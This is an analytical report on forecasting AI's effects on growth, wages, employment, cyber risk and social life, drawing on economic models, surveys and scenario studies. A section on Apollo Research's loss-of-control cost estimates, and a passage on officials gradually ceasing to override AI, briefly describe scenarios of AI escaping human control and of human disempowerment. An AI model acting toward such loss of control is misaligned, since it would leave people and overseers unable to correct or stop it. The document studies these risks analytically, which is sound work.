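Readers can easily check the calculation and question its inputs. The 23% comes from a study of computer vision (AI that interprets images), and the experiments tested early chatbots on writing and customer support. The result is best read as a forecast conditional on AI staying close to those tools. Other economists have used similar methods with more generous assumptions. Karger and colleagues report that Aghion and Bunel (2024) estimated gains of 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points a year, depending on adoption and on how many tasks firms can profitably automate. Even the low end of that range is at least seven times Acemoglu's figure.

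A fast scenario gives a much larger number. Suppose the whole economy resembled the claims department, with AI affecting 42% of tasks and reducing their cost by 40%:

42% × 40% ≈ 17%

That is about 25 times Acemoglu's result. The assumed cost saving is almost three times his, and the share of tasks is nine times his. Most of the difference therefore comes from the share of tasks, which depends on how many tasks AI can do and how many of those tasks employers give to it. A capability scenario covers only the first of these.

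### Why the formula fails for large changes

The formula is an approximation for small changes. An economy that saves 0.7% of its costs can produce about 0.7% more with the same resources. But an economy that saves 17% needs only 83% of its resources to produce the same output, so it could produce about 20% more with all of them.

Even this assumes that freed workers and machines can move to wherever they are useful, and bottlenecks may prevent that. A software team might need 100 days of work for each release, with 42 spent writing code and the rest on design, testing and approval. If AI cuts the coding time by 40%, a release takes 83 days of work. The team can then publish 20% more releases if the programmers can also do the testing, but no more than before if only specialists can test and they were already fully occupied.

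Repeated improvements to the same tasks also save less each time. Coding now takes 25 of the 83 days, so another 40% cut in coding time saves only 12% of the work, compared with 17% the first time. A forecaster who keeps multiplying by the original 42% share will overstate the gains.

The formula also leaves out new tasks, because it counts only the work that people already do. Automation has often created new kinds of jobs, and many economists expect AI to do so too. But Korinek and Suh argue that new jobs usually combine old basic tasks in a new way, so if AI can do all the basic tasks, it can do the new jobs as well. Prompt engineering, for example, consists of deciding what one wants, writing instructions, reading the answer and judging whether to try again.

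The formula also holds the amount of capital fixed. If AI makes investment more profitable, firms will build more data centres, robots and factories, and output will grow faster than it would from productivity gains alone.

Acemoglu's most important omission may be AI's effect on research. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, says he claims to cover all of AI's effects on the economy but leaves out the most important ones. It argues that productivity growth could double if more scientific fields used large amounts of computing power to make discoveries. This is a good reason not to treat his 0.7% as an upper limit, but it is weaker as a forecast because it depends on how much a lack of computing power is holding those fields back.

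If AI automated both production and research, the growth rate might keep rising, because better technology and more capital would each produce more of the other. Karger and colleagues cite Erdil and Besiroglu (2024), who estimated roughly even odds of growth far above recent rates by 2100 if people develop AI that can broadly replace human labour. Multiplying today's tasks by today's savings could neither produce such an outcome nor rule it out.

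### Wages in a race between automation and capital

Korinek and Suh built a model for the large changes the formula cannot handle. They divide all human work into tasks and rank these by complexity, which they think of mainly as the computing power a machine needs to do them. People can do every task, while machines can do only those below a level of complexity that rises steadily. The economy needs every kind of task, and doing more of one makes up poorly for doing less of another.

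Automation affects wages in opposite ways. When plentiful machines take over a task from scarce workers, the economy produces more and the remaining human tasks become more valuable. But the workers now crowd into fewer tasks, so each additional worker adds less. Investment helps workers, because more machines in the automated tasks make human labour the scarce ingredient again. Labour stays scarce as long as

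K / L > Φ / (1 − Φ)

where K is the amount of capital, L the amount of labour and Φ (phi) the share of tasks that machines can do. Korinek and Suh start their simulations with 4.6 units of capital per unit of labour and with machines able to do 61% of tasks. If the amount of capital never changed, labour would stop being scarce once machines could do 82% of tasks. From that point on, a unit of labour earns no more than a unit of capital.

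The table applies their equations and starting values to a few cases, with output and wages both set to 100 at the start.

| Share of tasks machines can do | Capital | Output | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 61% | Unchanged | 100 | 100 |
| 70% | Unchanged | 119 | 83 |
| 70% | Doubled | 163 | 156 |
| 82% | Unchanged | 131 | 36 |
| 100% | Doubled | 239 | 36 |

When machines can do 70% of tasks, wages are either 17% lower or 56% higher than at the start, depending only on how much firms have invested by then. Once machines can do everything, further investment doesn't raise wages, because an employer can always use a machine instead. Output still grows, but the extra income goes to the owners of capital.

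Whether machines will ever do all human tasks depends on whether there is an upper limit to the complexity of those tasks. Korinek and Suh suggest there may be one, because the human brain has finite computing capacity. Some work will always remain for people if there is no limit, or if societies reserve jobs such as priest and judge for humans.

They simulated four scenarios:

- In "business as usual", complexity has no limit and machines take over 1% of the remaining human tasks each year. Output and wages both grow by about 2% a year, much as they have over the past century.
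- In the "baseline AGI" scenario, machines can do everything after 20 years. Wages rise slightly at first and collapse before the 20 years are over.
- In the "aggressive AGI" scenario, full automation takes five years, and wages collapse after about three.
- In the "bout of automation", AI quickly takes over a large share of tasks but a long tail of difficult ones remains. Wages collapse, then start to recover around the ninth year, when investment has caught up.

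In the last scenario, a 20-year-old might spend most of her career after the recovery, while a 58-year-old would probably retire before it.

Wages can collapse even with an unlimited supply of human tasks, because automation can still outpace investment. With the chosen parameters, wages collapse permanently if the share of tasks left to people shrinks by more than 18% a year. Below that rate, they keep growing in the long run.

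The economy also grows by 18% a year after full automation. This rate is calculated from four parameters in the model: the productivity of capital (0.50), minus both the rate at which people discount the future (0.04) and the rate at which capital wears out (0.10), all divided by a measure of how much households dislike uneven consumption (2). None of these comes from evidence about AI systems, so the 18% is not a prediction about AI. Korinek and Suh present the simulations as illustrations, and the order of events in them deserves more attention than the growth rates.

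Modest changes to the assumptions also change some results. If land, minerals and other resources in fixed supply account for 10% of the value of production, wages peak after about ten years even in the "business as usual" scenario, and labour stops being scarce after about 25. But if society reserves enough jobs for people, wages can keep rising after machines can do everything.

The model cannot be used to estimate an unemployment rate because it assumes that everyone who wants to work has a job. Harm to workers therefore appears only as low pay. In a real economy with minimum wages and long contracts, some of that harm would probably appear as unemployment instead. The model also has one representative household, which owns all the capital and supplies all the labour, so its total income can rise even while its wage collapses. A worker with no savings would have no capital income to offset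 the lower wage.

Finally, employers in the model use machines as soon as the machines can do a task and there is enough capital. In *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), which uses the same four scenarios, the complexity of tasks and the speed of AI progress determine the path of output and wages, with no allowance for delays caused by hesitant hospitals or slow regulators.

### How fast would capable AI spread?

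Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, think hesitation like the hospitals' will largely determine how quickly AI affects the economy. In their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, they compare AI to electricity and expect its effects to be profound but slow, even if capabilities continue to advance fast. They describe four stages: developers build models, companies turn the models into products, people learn to use the products, and organisations and laws adapt. Each stage has its own speed limits, and better models don't remove most of them.

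One of their examples is air traffic control, which still relies on mid-20th-century technology although the consequences of failing to modernise it are obvious. The problem there is getting many organisations to change together, which a more capable computer would not solve. Wladawsky-Berger (2025), a technology writer, notes that they treat highly consequential tasks separately. They expect AI to spread especially slowly where mistakes are dangerous.

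The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, disagreed in a 2025 reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. Much of the argument concerns medicine. Narayanan and Kapoor had pointed to a tool for predicting sepsis made by Epic, a hospital software company. The tool seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. They had also reviewed about 50 uses of software that predicts how individuals will behave, such as estimates of criminal risk, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical methods.

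The AI Futures Project replied that these examples involve an earlier kind of AI. A hospital that buys a specialised prediction tool needs meetings, a contract, technicians and training, whereas a doctor who wants a second opinion can just open a chatbot. The group cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year. It concludes that the boldest users determine how fast AI is adopted, and that cautious institutions matter less than Narayanan and Kapoor think.

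These percentages measure how many people use AI at all, not how much of their work it does. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study which found that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but that this use made up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The study estimated the resulting gain in labour productivity at 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which is the share of hours multiplied by a saving of 25%, much as in Acemoglu's formula.

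The AI Futures Project objects that hours of AI use are a poor measure of importance, because an official could get a tariff rate from a chatbot in a single session and affect world trade. This is a fair point about influence, but hours are the better measure for estimating effects on jobs. An employer can't eliminate a job just because the employee asks AI one important question a week.

The two camps also focus on different adopters. In the *AI 2027* story, the most important adopters are AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies face little regulation and know how to use their own products, so they could speed up their research long before insurers or hospitals changed how they work. The resulting AI might then help overcome obstacles elsewhere, for instance by persuading officials to cut red tape. The group accepts that industry has more barriers, since firms would need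 robots and refitted factories, but does not think they are insurmountable.

Narayanan and Kapoor deny that AI could clear its own path in this way, because many of the limits lie outside the AI system. Today's adoption figures cannot settle the dispute, which is about what a far more capable AI could do. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement the two sides published in Asterisk in 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their framework, which predicts slower change, will have failed or will no longer be useful if "strong AGI" is in use within a decade. They do not expect this, because they think such a system could develop only through real-world experience, which takes time.

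One of Narayanan and Kapoor's own examples can support both sides. Some chatbots offer "thinking" models, which work through a problem before they answer. Nearly a year after the first one came out, hardly any ChatGPT users had tried them, although this took only a few clicks. Then OpenAI released GPT-5, which switches to the thinking model automatically, and their use rose sharply. Habits had slowed the adoption of a better technology for months, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, but a product change overcame them almost at once. Other barriers, such as an insurer's procedures or a country's laws, are harder to change than a default setting.

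The dispute affects how a planner should respond to a new model. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, neither an impressive model nor a disappointing one is a reason to change an employment estimate for the next few years. If the AI Futures Project is right, a model that greatly speeds up AI research should lead the planner to expect all the estimated effects sooner, even if few firms outside the AI industry are using it yet.

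### What the employment evidence shows so far

Programming is a good place to look for early effects because many programmers adopted AI quickly. The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that coding activity had increased far more than software releases. We would expect this if design, testing or approval had become the bottleneck, as in the software team above. Programmers may also be using AI for experiments and internal tools that they never meant to release, and some of the increase may come from longer code that achieves the same result. In any case, an estimate of economic gains based on the amount of code would be too high.

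Most of the debate about jobs concerns young workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) looked at American workers aged 22 to 25 after generative AI came into wide use. Karger and colleagues report that these workers' employment in the most exposed occupations fell by 13% relative to less exposed ones, with little effect on older workers. The 13% is a difference between groups, not the share of young workers who lost their jobs. It could arise without any dismissals if employers hired fewer beginners for exposed work and kept hiring them for other work.

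The pattern is what one would expect if AI replaced beginners but not experienced staff. But many exposed occupations are office jobs in industries such as software, where firms may have cut back on junior staff because of weaker demand or higher borrowing costs. A comparison between occupations can't easily separate these causes from AI, because they affect many of the same people at the same time.

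Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) tried to separate them with Danish data. They found a similar decline among workers at the start of their careers, then checked whether it was larger at firms that had adopted generative AI, as it should be if AI were replacing beginners. Karger and colleagues report that the decline was not strongly linked to employers' use of AI. This seriously weakens the simplest explanation, that firms buy AI and then hire fewer graduates.

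AI could still have affected employment in ways the Danish comparison would miss. A firm that hasn't adopted AI might stop hiring because it expects to adopt it soon, and a translation agency might lose work because its clients use AI themselves. Both would count as non-adopters. Official adoption may also understate actual use if employees use chatbots without telling their managers. But until there is evidence for these possibilities, the Danish study is a good reason to doubt that AI caused most of the American gap.

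Stable wages are weak evidence that demand for labour has held up. Davis (2026) found that since late 2022 employment in highly exposed sectors has grown more slowly than in the rest of the economy, but wages in those sectors have not fallen. In Korinek and Suh's model, workers displaced by machines accept lower pay. Employers may instead hire fewer people and leave salaries alone. Average pay can even rise when a firm stops hiring beginners, because beginners earn less than everyone else.

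Gimbel and colleagues (2025) found that the mix of occupations across the whole American workforce, sorted by exposure to AI, had stayed broadly stable. This is compatible with a real effect on young workers, because they are such a small group. Suppose that people aged 22 to 25 make up 7% of all workers, and that a fifth of them have highly exposed jobs. A 13% shortfall in those jobs would be less than 0.2% of total employment, which ordinary economic fluctuations could easily hide. A ministry that tracks only the national total could miss it for years.

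Extending the 13% gap into the future as a trend would be equally risky. The insurer with 100 claims handlers stops hiring for about three and a half years, then needs to replace people who leave, so it has openings for young applicants again even though it uses as much AI as before. If the AI becomes able to do more of the work in the meantime, the hiring freeze continues. The employment figures would look the same in both cases for the first three years.

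## How are scenarios mapped onto security, politics and everyday life?

Economists can compare estimates of jobs or wages with official statistics, and they have decades of theory about how both respond to new machines. Researchers have much less data and theory for estimating how an AI scenario would affect national security, elections or friendship. For disasters and crimes, they usually either use the harm from a similar past event as their estimate or multiply together estimates for each step that leads to the harm. Both methods give rough answers, and neither works well for slow changes such as a loss of trust or a shift in political power.

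### Borrowing the cost of a past disaster

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) estimates the monetary cost of scenarios in which people lose control of AI systems. The team, from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, reviewed 130 works and found 40 such scenarios, but only 12 had enough detail for a cost estimate. The team used existing estimates for the same or a very similar event for half of these, and made its own rough calculations for the rest. The table shows six of the 12.

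| Scenario | Basis of the estimate | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| AI helps terrorists release biological weapons | COVID-19 | $14.4 trillion |
| AI releases a far deadlier virus | Black Death, with each life valued at $50,000 | $120 trillion |
| People have to shut down a network of automated companies | Great Depression | $16.7 trillion |
| An AI security system paralyses American infrastructure | Hurricanes Sandy and Maria, scaled up to the whole country | $13.3 trillion |
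| Military AI escalates a clash between the US and China | Estimates for a conflict over Taiwan | $5.5 trillion |
| AI email assistants make people anxious and distrustful | One percentage point more American adults with anxiety disorders | $6.3 billion a year |

The bioweapon scenario contains little about the attacks' effects except that they throw "the world into chaos". Stix and colleagues assumed a cost like that of COVID-19 and averaged two published estimates of it, $13.8 trillion and $15 trillion. The narrow range between these estimates leaves out the much larger uncertainty about whether an attack would resemble COVID-19 at all. The comparison assumes a similar death rate, similar lockdowns and vaccines that arrive about as quickly. But the attackers in the scenario release weapons around the world simultaneously, and they could do it again.

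For the deadlier virus, the team instead assumed that 25% to 35% of the world's population would die and valued each life at $50,000, a figure Richard Posner, an American judge, used in 2004. The COVID-19 estimates were not calculated from a value per death. At $50,000 per life, 20 million COVID-19 deaths would cost $1 trillion, about a fourteenth of the figure in the table. The table therefore doesn't show that the second pandemic would be eight times as bad as the first.

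The Great Depression estimate leaves out most of the harm in its scenario. It applies the fall in world output between 1929 and 1932, about 15%, to today's output, which gives a loss of $16.7 trillion. But the scenario describes decades of economic dislocation. If output stayed 15% below normal for 20 years, the loss would be $334 trillion, ignoring growth and interest. The team calls its $16.7 trillion figure extremely conservative.

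The infrastructure estimate of $13.3 trillion is the midpoint of two very different numbers. If Hurricane Sandy had struck the whole United States as hard as it struck New York and New Jersey in 2012, the damage would have been about $1.3 trillion. The corresponding figure for Hurricane Maria, which cost Puerto Rico 87% of a year's output in 2017, is $25.4 trillion. The geometric mean, another common kind of average, would give $5.7 trillion. Scaling up from regional disasters may understate the harm, because a country struck everywhere at once has no unaffected regions to send help.

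Stix and colleagues also plotted each scenario's severity against its persistence, or how hard the harm is to stop. They used the same cost estimate for both, so the graph contains only one measurement. They concede that cost may not be a perfect proxy. The oddest result is for human extinction. They averaged an older estimate with the total wealth of the world to get a cost of $543.5 trillion, which is only 38 times their figure for COVID-19.

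The method is still useful for rough sorting. The team adapted a threshold of $1.4 billion from a US government assessment of national-level threats, and the estimates for 10 of the 12 scenarios are more than a thousand times higher. Even a large error would not bring them below the threshold. But a government could not use these figures alone to decide how much to spend on prevention, because the team did not estimate how likely each scenario is.

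### Multiplying along a chain

Cyberattacks happen often enough for researchers to count them, so they can build an estimate from its parts:

expected harm per year = groups × attempts per group × chance of success × damage per success

Suppose 100 criminal groups each attempt two large attacks a year, 5% of attempts succeed, and each success causes $10 million in damage. On average, ten of the 200 attempts succeed each year, so the expected harm is $100 million a year.

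*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes how to add AI to such a chain. Researchers first estimate each link for attackers who use little or no AI. They then choose indicators of AI capability, such as scores on standard tests, and ask experts how much each link would change if AI reached a given score. Finally, a computer simulation like the one behind the *AI 2027* dates combines the experts' answers into a range of possible harm.

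The harm due to AI is the difference between the total with AI and the total without it. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) uses this formula for cyberattacks:

AI-enabled harm = (volume × success × damage, with AI) − (volume × success × damage, without AI)

Volume here means the number of attempts by all groups. Suppose AI brings in 20 more groups, raises attempts to three per group and raises the success rate to 6%. The resulting 360 attempts cause $216 million of harm, of which $116 million is due to AI. The formula can only partly attribute this extra harm to each link independently, although the paper presents it as a way to do so. The additional attempts alone would add $80 million and the higher success rate alone would add $20 million. The remaining $16 million arises only because both changed.

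The paper's main calculation holds the damage per success fixed, so it would leave out the added damage if AI helped criminals pick richer victims. Researchers can vary the damage in a separate check.

Defenders' responses are harder to include. If the number of groups doubles, the formula doubles the harm, which assumes that everyone else carries on as before. But more attacks would probably lead banks to share warnings, insurers to insist on backups and software companies to fix flaws faster, perhaps with AI. The table shows how much these responses could matter in the example.

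| Case | Groups | Attempts each | Success rate | Damage per success | Yearly harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 2 | 5% | $10 million | $100 million |
| Groups double, nothing else changes | 200 | 2 | 5% | $10 million | $200 million |
| Companies also fix flaws faster | 200 | 2 | 3% | $10 million | $120 million |
| Victims also keep better backups | 200 | 2 | 3% | $7 million | $84 million |
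| Groups double and AI helps them faster than it helps defenders | 200 | 3 | 8% | $10 million | $480 million |

New groups may also be less skilled than those already active, which would lower the average success rate even without better defences. But if companies spend an extra $50 million a year to keep total damage at $100 million, society is still $50 million a year worse off. Attackers may also move from well-defended banks to schools and clinics that cannot afford the same protection.

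In two of the British scenarios for 2030, AI is equally capable, but defences generally keep pace with attacks in one (Slow Burn) and fall behind in the other (Open Frontier).

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) reports results from a set of such models, including models of ransomware attacks on small and large businesses. (Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays.) In these models, AI generally increases the number of attacks, because existing attackers try more often and new ones join in. But the number of espionage attacks by the most capable class of attacker falls when they use state-of-the-art AI. One plausible explanation is that spies who succeed more often need fewer attempts, each of which risks exposing them. If so, a government that tracked only the number of attacks might think it was safer while it was losing more secrets.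 These results depend on the models' assumptions and are not counts of real attacks.

Errors multiply along the chain too. If the true value of each link in the first example could be anywhere from half to double the estimate, the yearly harm could be as low as $6 million or as high as $1.6 billion. These extremes require every estimate to be wrong in the same direction. If the errors are independent and each follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, they partly cancel out, and the range narrows to about $25 million to $400 million. But the errors may well be correlated, because an expert who overestimates how much AI helps with one link will probably overestimate the others.

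Expected harm also doesn't measure how the damage is spread over time. A 1% chance each year of a single $10 billion attack has the same expected annual cost, $100 million, as ten ordinary attacks a year. An insurer could pay for the ordinary attacks out of its premiums, but the large one might bankrupt it.

### From a test score to a success rate

The weakest part of a chain model is often the step from an AI's test scores to what people achieve with it. Researchers usually have to ask experts to estimate this step, but in 2026 Hong and colleagues published a randomised trial that measured it in biology. In the trial, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks, some with help from mid-2025 AI models and others with only the internet. Although such models did well on written biology tests, the novices with AI were not significantly more likely to complete the whole set of tasks. They did somewhat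 better on parts of it.

A forecast of the novices' success based on the models' test scores would probably have overestimated the danger, because a written test measures whether AI can give a correct answer. A beginner in a laboratory also has to understand the answer, carry it out by hand and notice when something has gone wrong.

Very few people in either group completed everything, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit from AI. It also provides little evidence about newer models or about trained biologists, who may be better at using AI's advice. In a chain model, the result would be a reason to lower the estimated success rate for novices using the AI of 2025, and to keep a wide range around it.

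The gap between test and outcome may be smaller in cybersecurity, where AI can carry out many of the steps itself. Forecasters therefore shouldn't apply the laboratory result to computer crime, or assume that higher AI hacking scores mean an equal gain in what a novice biologist can do.

### Loneliness, trust and power

The scenario about email assistants is the closest to everyday life of the 12 that Stix and colleagues priced. In it, people become more anxious about writing to others and more distrustful of them as they let AI write their messages. The team assumed that this would give another 1% of American adults, or 2.74 million people, an anxiety disorder, and multiplied that number by $2,305, the additional yearly medical cost per person. The 1% is a guess, and the calculation counts only medical costs, so it leaves out people who stop trusting colleagues but never see a doctor.

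The Government Office for Science acknowledges a similar gap in its 2026 scenarios. None of the six uncertainties it used to build them focuses on social effects, although the scenarios mention some. The Office suggests that officials who need more should work out for themselves how the scenarios would affect loneliness, job quality, inequality and engagement in education.

The scores for capability and adoption are a poor guide to these effects. Slow Burn has the lowest score for both, yet in that scenario many young people depend on AI companions for friendship, therapy and romance and become less motivated to form human relationships. Companions could be just as common in the other four scenarios, because the Office wrote each story around that scenario's most pressing issues and warns that a point made in one may apply to all. Readers therefore can't tell from the set which scenario would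 be worst for a lonely teenager.

A chain model of loneliness might multiply the number of people who use AI companions by the hours they spend and the effect of each hour. That effect isn't necessarily harmful. An hour with a companion may comfort someone who would otherwise be alone, but isolate someone who would otherwise have met friends. Suppose that 40 of 100 users would have been alone and each become one point less lonely, while the other 60 become one point lonelier. Loneliness then rises by a net 20 points, but it would fall by 20 if the sizes of the two groups were swapped. Figures on how many people use companions can't establish whether the net effect is harmful, because they don't show what each person would have done instead.

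Learning is also difficult to model because performance can improve while ability declines. In Augmented Growth, AI makes workers more productive, but many lose skills and struggle when the systems fail. Productivity statistics would show only the gain until a failure occurred. Schools could have the same problem with marks if pupils hand in better essays but learn less from writing them.

Trust complicates the models further because AI affects it and it in turn affects AI adoption. In Slow Burn, hostile states use AI agents to sway voters, which erodes trust in elections, and public opposition to AI deters some organisations from using it. The Office says that trust could be one of the most important influences on adoption. A model that runs only from capability to adoption to social effects would leave out this feedback, so it could predict a steady rise in AI use in a country where a scandal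 is about to stop it.

Shifts in political power may be the hardest of these effects to estimate, because they can happen without any event that researchers could count or price. In Transformation Economy, people keep the final say over major strategic decisions but override AI less and less, so their influence gradually declines. A ministry could track the share of AI recommendations that its officials reject. But if that share fell from 20% to 2%, the AI might have improved or the officials might have stopped checking. The ministry would need independent audits of the decisions to tell which.

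Stix and colleagues left human disempowerment out of their analysis because it was too uncertain for their method, and they treated a scenario as concrete only if they could estimate its cost. Both choices are reasonable for their purpose, but they favour sudden disasters over slow political change. A reader who takes the scenarios with cost estimates as a list of the main dangers will overlook those whose cost nobody knows how to estimate.

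### Why do forecasts of life satisfaction barely change?

Forecasters can predict how satisfied people will be with their lives overall instead of modelling each social effect. Karger and colleagues included this in their survey, using the Cantril ladder, on which people rate their lives from 0 (the worst possible) to 10 (the best possible). The American average in 2024 was 6.72.

| Economists' median forecast | Slow AI progress | Moderate | Rapid |
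|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 6.7 | 6.6 | 6.5 |
| 2050 | 6.7 | 6.5 | 6.5 |

The scenarios range from AI that is a capable assistant to AI that surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks, but the forecasts differ by only 0.2 points. The superforecasters' median for 2050 was higher, at 7.0 in every scenario.

There are some good reasons to expect little change. The economists also forecast that unemployment in 2050 would be 6% under rapid progress and 5% under slow progress, and that the median household would have about 9% more income under rapid progress. If both forecasts are right, the harm from higher unemployment and the benefit from higher income could roughly cancel out. People also get used to many changes in their circumstances, and national averages usually move slowly.

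However, average satisfaction can barely change even when many people are badly harmed. Suppose that AI ends the careers of 10% of people and lowers their satisfaction by 1.5 points, while better services raise everyone else's by 0.1 points. The national average falls by only 0.06 points. A forecaster who expected this would still give nearly the same answer for every scenario. The medians in the table can also hide disagreement, since they would stay at 6.5 if half the economists expected a much happier country and half a much unhappier one.

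The forecasts are probably flat more because respondents lacked a model of AI's effects than because they knew those effects would be small. Respondents had to work out for themselves how AI would change friendships, schools, health and politics, and how much each of those matters to people. Without an established way to do this, the safest answer is a number close to today's. The superforecasters' identical answers also suggest that they lacked a model, because a forecaster with a detailed one would be unlikely to arrive at exactly 7.0 for such different scenarios. Building a better model would require surveys that follow the same people for years as their use of AI changes, and ideally experiments that give some of them access earlier than others.

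Specialists consider this work unfinished even in cybersecurity, where chain models already exist. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) sets an agenda for the field, drawing on more than 20 experts from industry, government and civil society. It includes analytical frameworks that connect AI capabilities to their effects on cybersecurity and society, but the experts did not rate these among the ten most important priorities. They rated a national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging AI systems highest.

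## Should scenarios be given probabilities, and what changes when they are?

A finance ministry may have a tax revenue estimate for each of five AI scenarios, but it can adopt only one budget. The usual way to combine the estimates is to weight each by the probability of its scenario. The British government, the OECD paper and the Centre for Future Generations do not assign probabilities to their scenarios, so a ministry that wants a weighted estimate has to supply the probabilities itself.

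### What the weighted average requires

The overall expected outcome is the average of the scenarios' expected outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. This calculation is valid only if the scenarios exclude one another and together cover every case, so that their probabilities add up to 100%.

Suppose an analyst uses two scenarios, "AI replaces many office workers" and "AI makes the country richer". AI could do both, so she would count some futures twice, or it could do neither, so she would leave some out.

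The five British scenarios for 2030 overlap and don't cover every possible outcome. The real 2030 could combine the cheap open-weight models of Open Frontier with the stable employment of Augmented Growth, and would then belong partly to both. A 2030 in which employers hardly use very capable AI would belong to none of the five. The Government Office for Science never claimed otherwise, but this means an official cannot sensibly split 100% probability among the scenarios.

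A vivid, detailed scenario can also seem likely because each step is plausible, even when the whole story is improbable. If a story makes ten independent claims, each with an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true is only 11%. Probabilities make more sense for broad categories, such as "AI can do most remote office work by 2030", which include many different stories.

### A survey designed for probabilities

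Karger and colleagues used broad categories of this kind in their survey, which ran from October 2025 to February 2026. They described three levels of AI capability at the end of 2030:

- In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant. It writes literature reviews as well as a good PhD student and handles half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day.
- In the moderate scenario, AI handles almost all freelance software jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can.
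- In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It does years of research in months or even days, and robots can help in any home or factory.

Respondents estimated the probability that a panel of experts would judge each scenario to be the best overall match for reality. This wording makes the scenarios mutually exclusive and exhaustive, because almost any future has one best match among the three. But some futures match none of them well. If AI in 2030 writes superb software but cannot unload a dishwasher, the panel still has to put it in one of the three categories.

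| Group | Respondents | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 69 | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% |
| AI experts | 52 | 38.1% | 45.9% | 16.1% |
| Superforecasters | 38 | 45.0% | 42.4% | 12.6% |
| General public | 401 | 40.8% | 41.0% | 18.1% |

The probabilities are averages, and individual estimates varied widely. A quarter of the economists gave the slow scenario less than 17%, and another quarter gave it 60% or more. The AI experts were 27 people from AI companies and 25 from policy research.

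The sample has some weaknesses. The team invited 4,866 experts, but only about 3% completed the survey, which took eight hours on average. The economists who completed it were younger and more often European than those invited. The team weighted the answers to correct for this, but could not correct for any difference in interest in AI. It also invited Nobel laureates and other famous economists, but only two of the 69 economists in the sample came from that group.

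The next table shows the economists' median forecasts for the United States. The "overall" columns contain unconditional forecasts, which account for every scenario. Growth rates are annual averages over five years.

| Outcome | Recent figure | 2030 overall | 2030 if rapid | 2050 overall | 2050 if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Productivity growth (total factor productivity) | 1.0% | 1.2% | 2.0% | 1.5% | 2.5% |
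| Adults in the labour force | 62.6% | 61.0% | 59.3% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| Wealth held by the richest 10% of households | 71.2% | 73.2% | 75.0% | 75.0% | 80.0% |

The labour force includes everyone who has a job or is looking for one.

On average, the economists gave a 61% chance to moderate or rapid progress, yet they expected growth to stay close to its present rate. In their written explanations, they cited the slow spread of earlier technologies, an ageing population, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips. The team suggests that respondents may also have stayed too close to the historical data, which the survey displayed prominently.

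Karger and colleagues note in a summary of the study that even 3.5% growth has precedents, although the United States has not exceeded it over a ten-year period since 1992–2001. A lasting difference of one percentage point would matter a great deal. They calculate that the American economy in 2050 would be worth $54.7 trillion on the rapid path and $43.7 trillion on the path the economists expect. The AI experts' median forecast was higher, at 5.3% growth in 2050 under rapid progress. No group's median came near the 30% a year that some researchers have discussed.

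### Does the weighted average match the overall forecast?

The economists' median growth forecasts for 2050 were 2.0% in the slow scenario, 2.8% in the moderate one and 3.5% in the rapid one. Weighted by their average probabilities, these give

0.386 × 2.0% + 0.474 × 2.8% + 0.140 × 3.5% ≈ 2.6%

The economists' median overall forecast was 2.5%, which is close to the calculated figure. The same calculation works well for some other outcomes and less well for one.

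| Outcome | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | Weighted average | Stated overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth, 2030 | 2.0% | 2.6% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| GDP growth, 2050 | 2.0% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 2.6% | 2.5% |
| Labour force participation, 2050 | 59.2% | 57.0% | 55.0% | 57.6% | 58.3% |
| Wealth of the richest 10%, 2050 | 73.1% | 75.0% | 80.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |

The gap of 0.7 percentage points in labour force participation corresponds to about two million American adults today. The gap does not prove there was a mistake, because the formula applies to averages and these forecasts are medians.

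Weighting a group's median forecast for each scenario by its probability can give a different result from the group's median overall forecast, even when each forecaster is consistent. Suppose three economists each give a slow and a fast scenario a 50% chance. The first expects 1% growth in the slow scenario and 5% in the fast one, so her overall forecast is 3%. The second expects 2% in both, and the third expects 3% in both. The median forecast is 2% for the slow scenario and 3% for the fast one, which gives a weighted average of 2.5%, but the median of their overall forecasts (3%, 2% and 3%) is 3%.

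The exact probabilities matter much to the weighted forecast only if the scenarios lead to very different outcomes. If the chance of rapid progress doubled from 14% to 28% and the other two probabilities shrank in proportion, the forecast for 2050 would rise only from 2.6% to 2.7%. But if the economists kept their 14% and expected the economy to grow by 18% a year under rapid progress, as it does after full automation in Korinek and Suh's model, the forecast would be 4.6%, and over half of it would come from that scenario.

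### How much would it help to know the scenario?

Even someone who knew which scenario was coming would remain very unsure about growth. The three medians for 2050 span 1.5 percentage points, and their probability-weighted standard deviation is about half a point. For the rapid scenario alone, the economists' forecasts run from 1.0% to 7.0%. These two figures are the medians of the economists' 10th and 90th percentile forecasts.

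Statisticians separate these two kinds of uncertainty with the law of total variance:

total variance = variance between scenarios + average variance within scenarios

Karger and colleagues split the variance in the economists' forecasts into differences between scenarios and uncertainty within them, treating slow and moderate progress as a single scenario. For growth in 2050, differences between scenarios accounted for 5% of the total variance, and uncertainty within them accounted for the other 95%.

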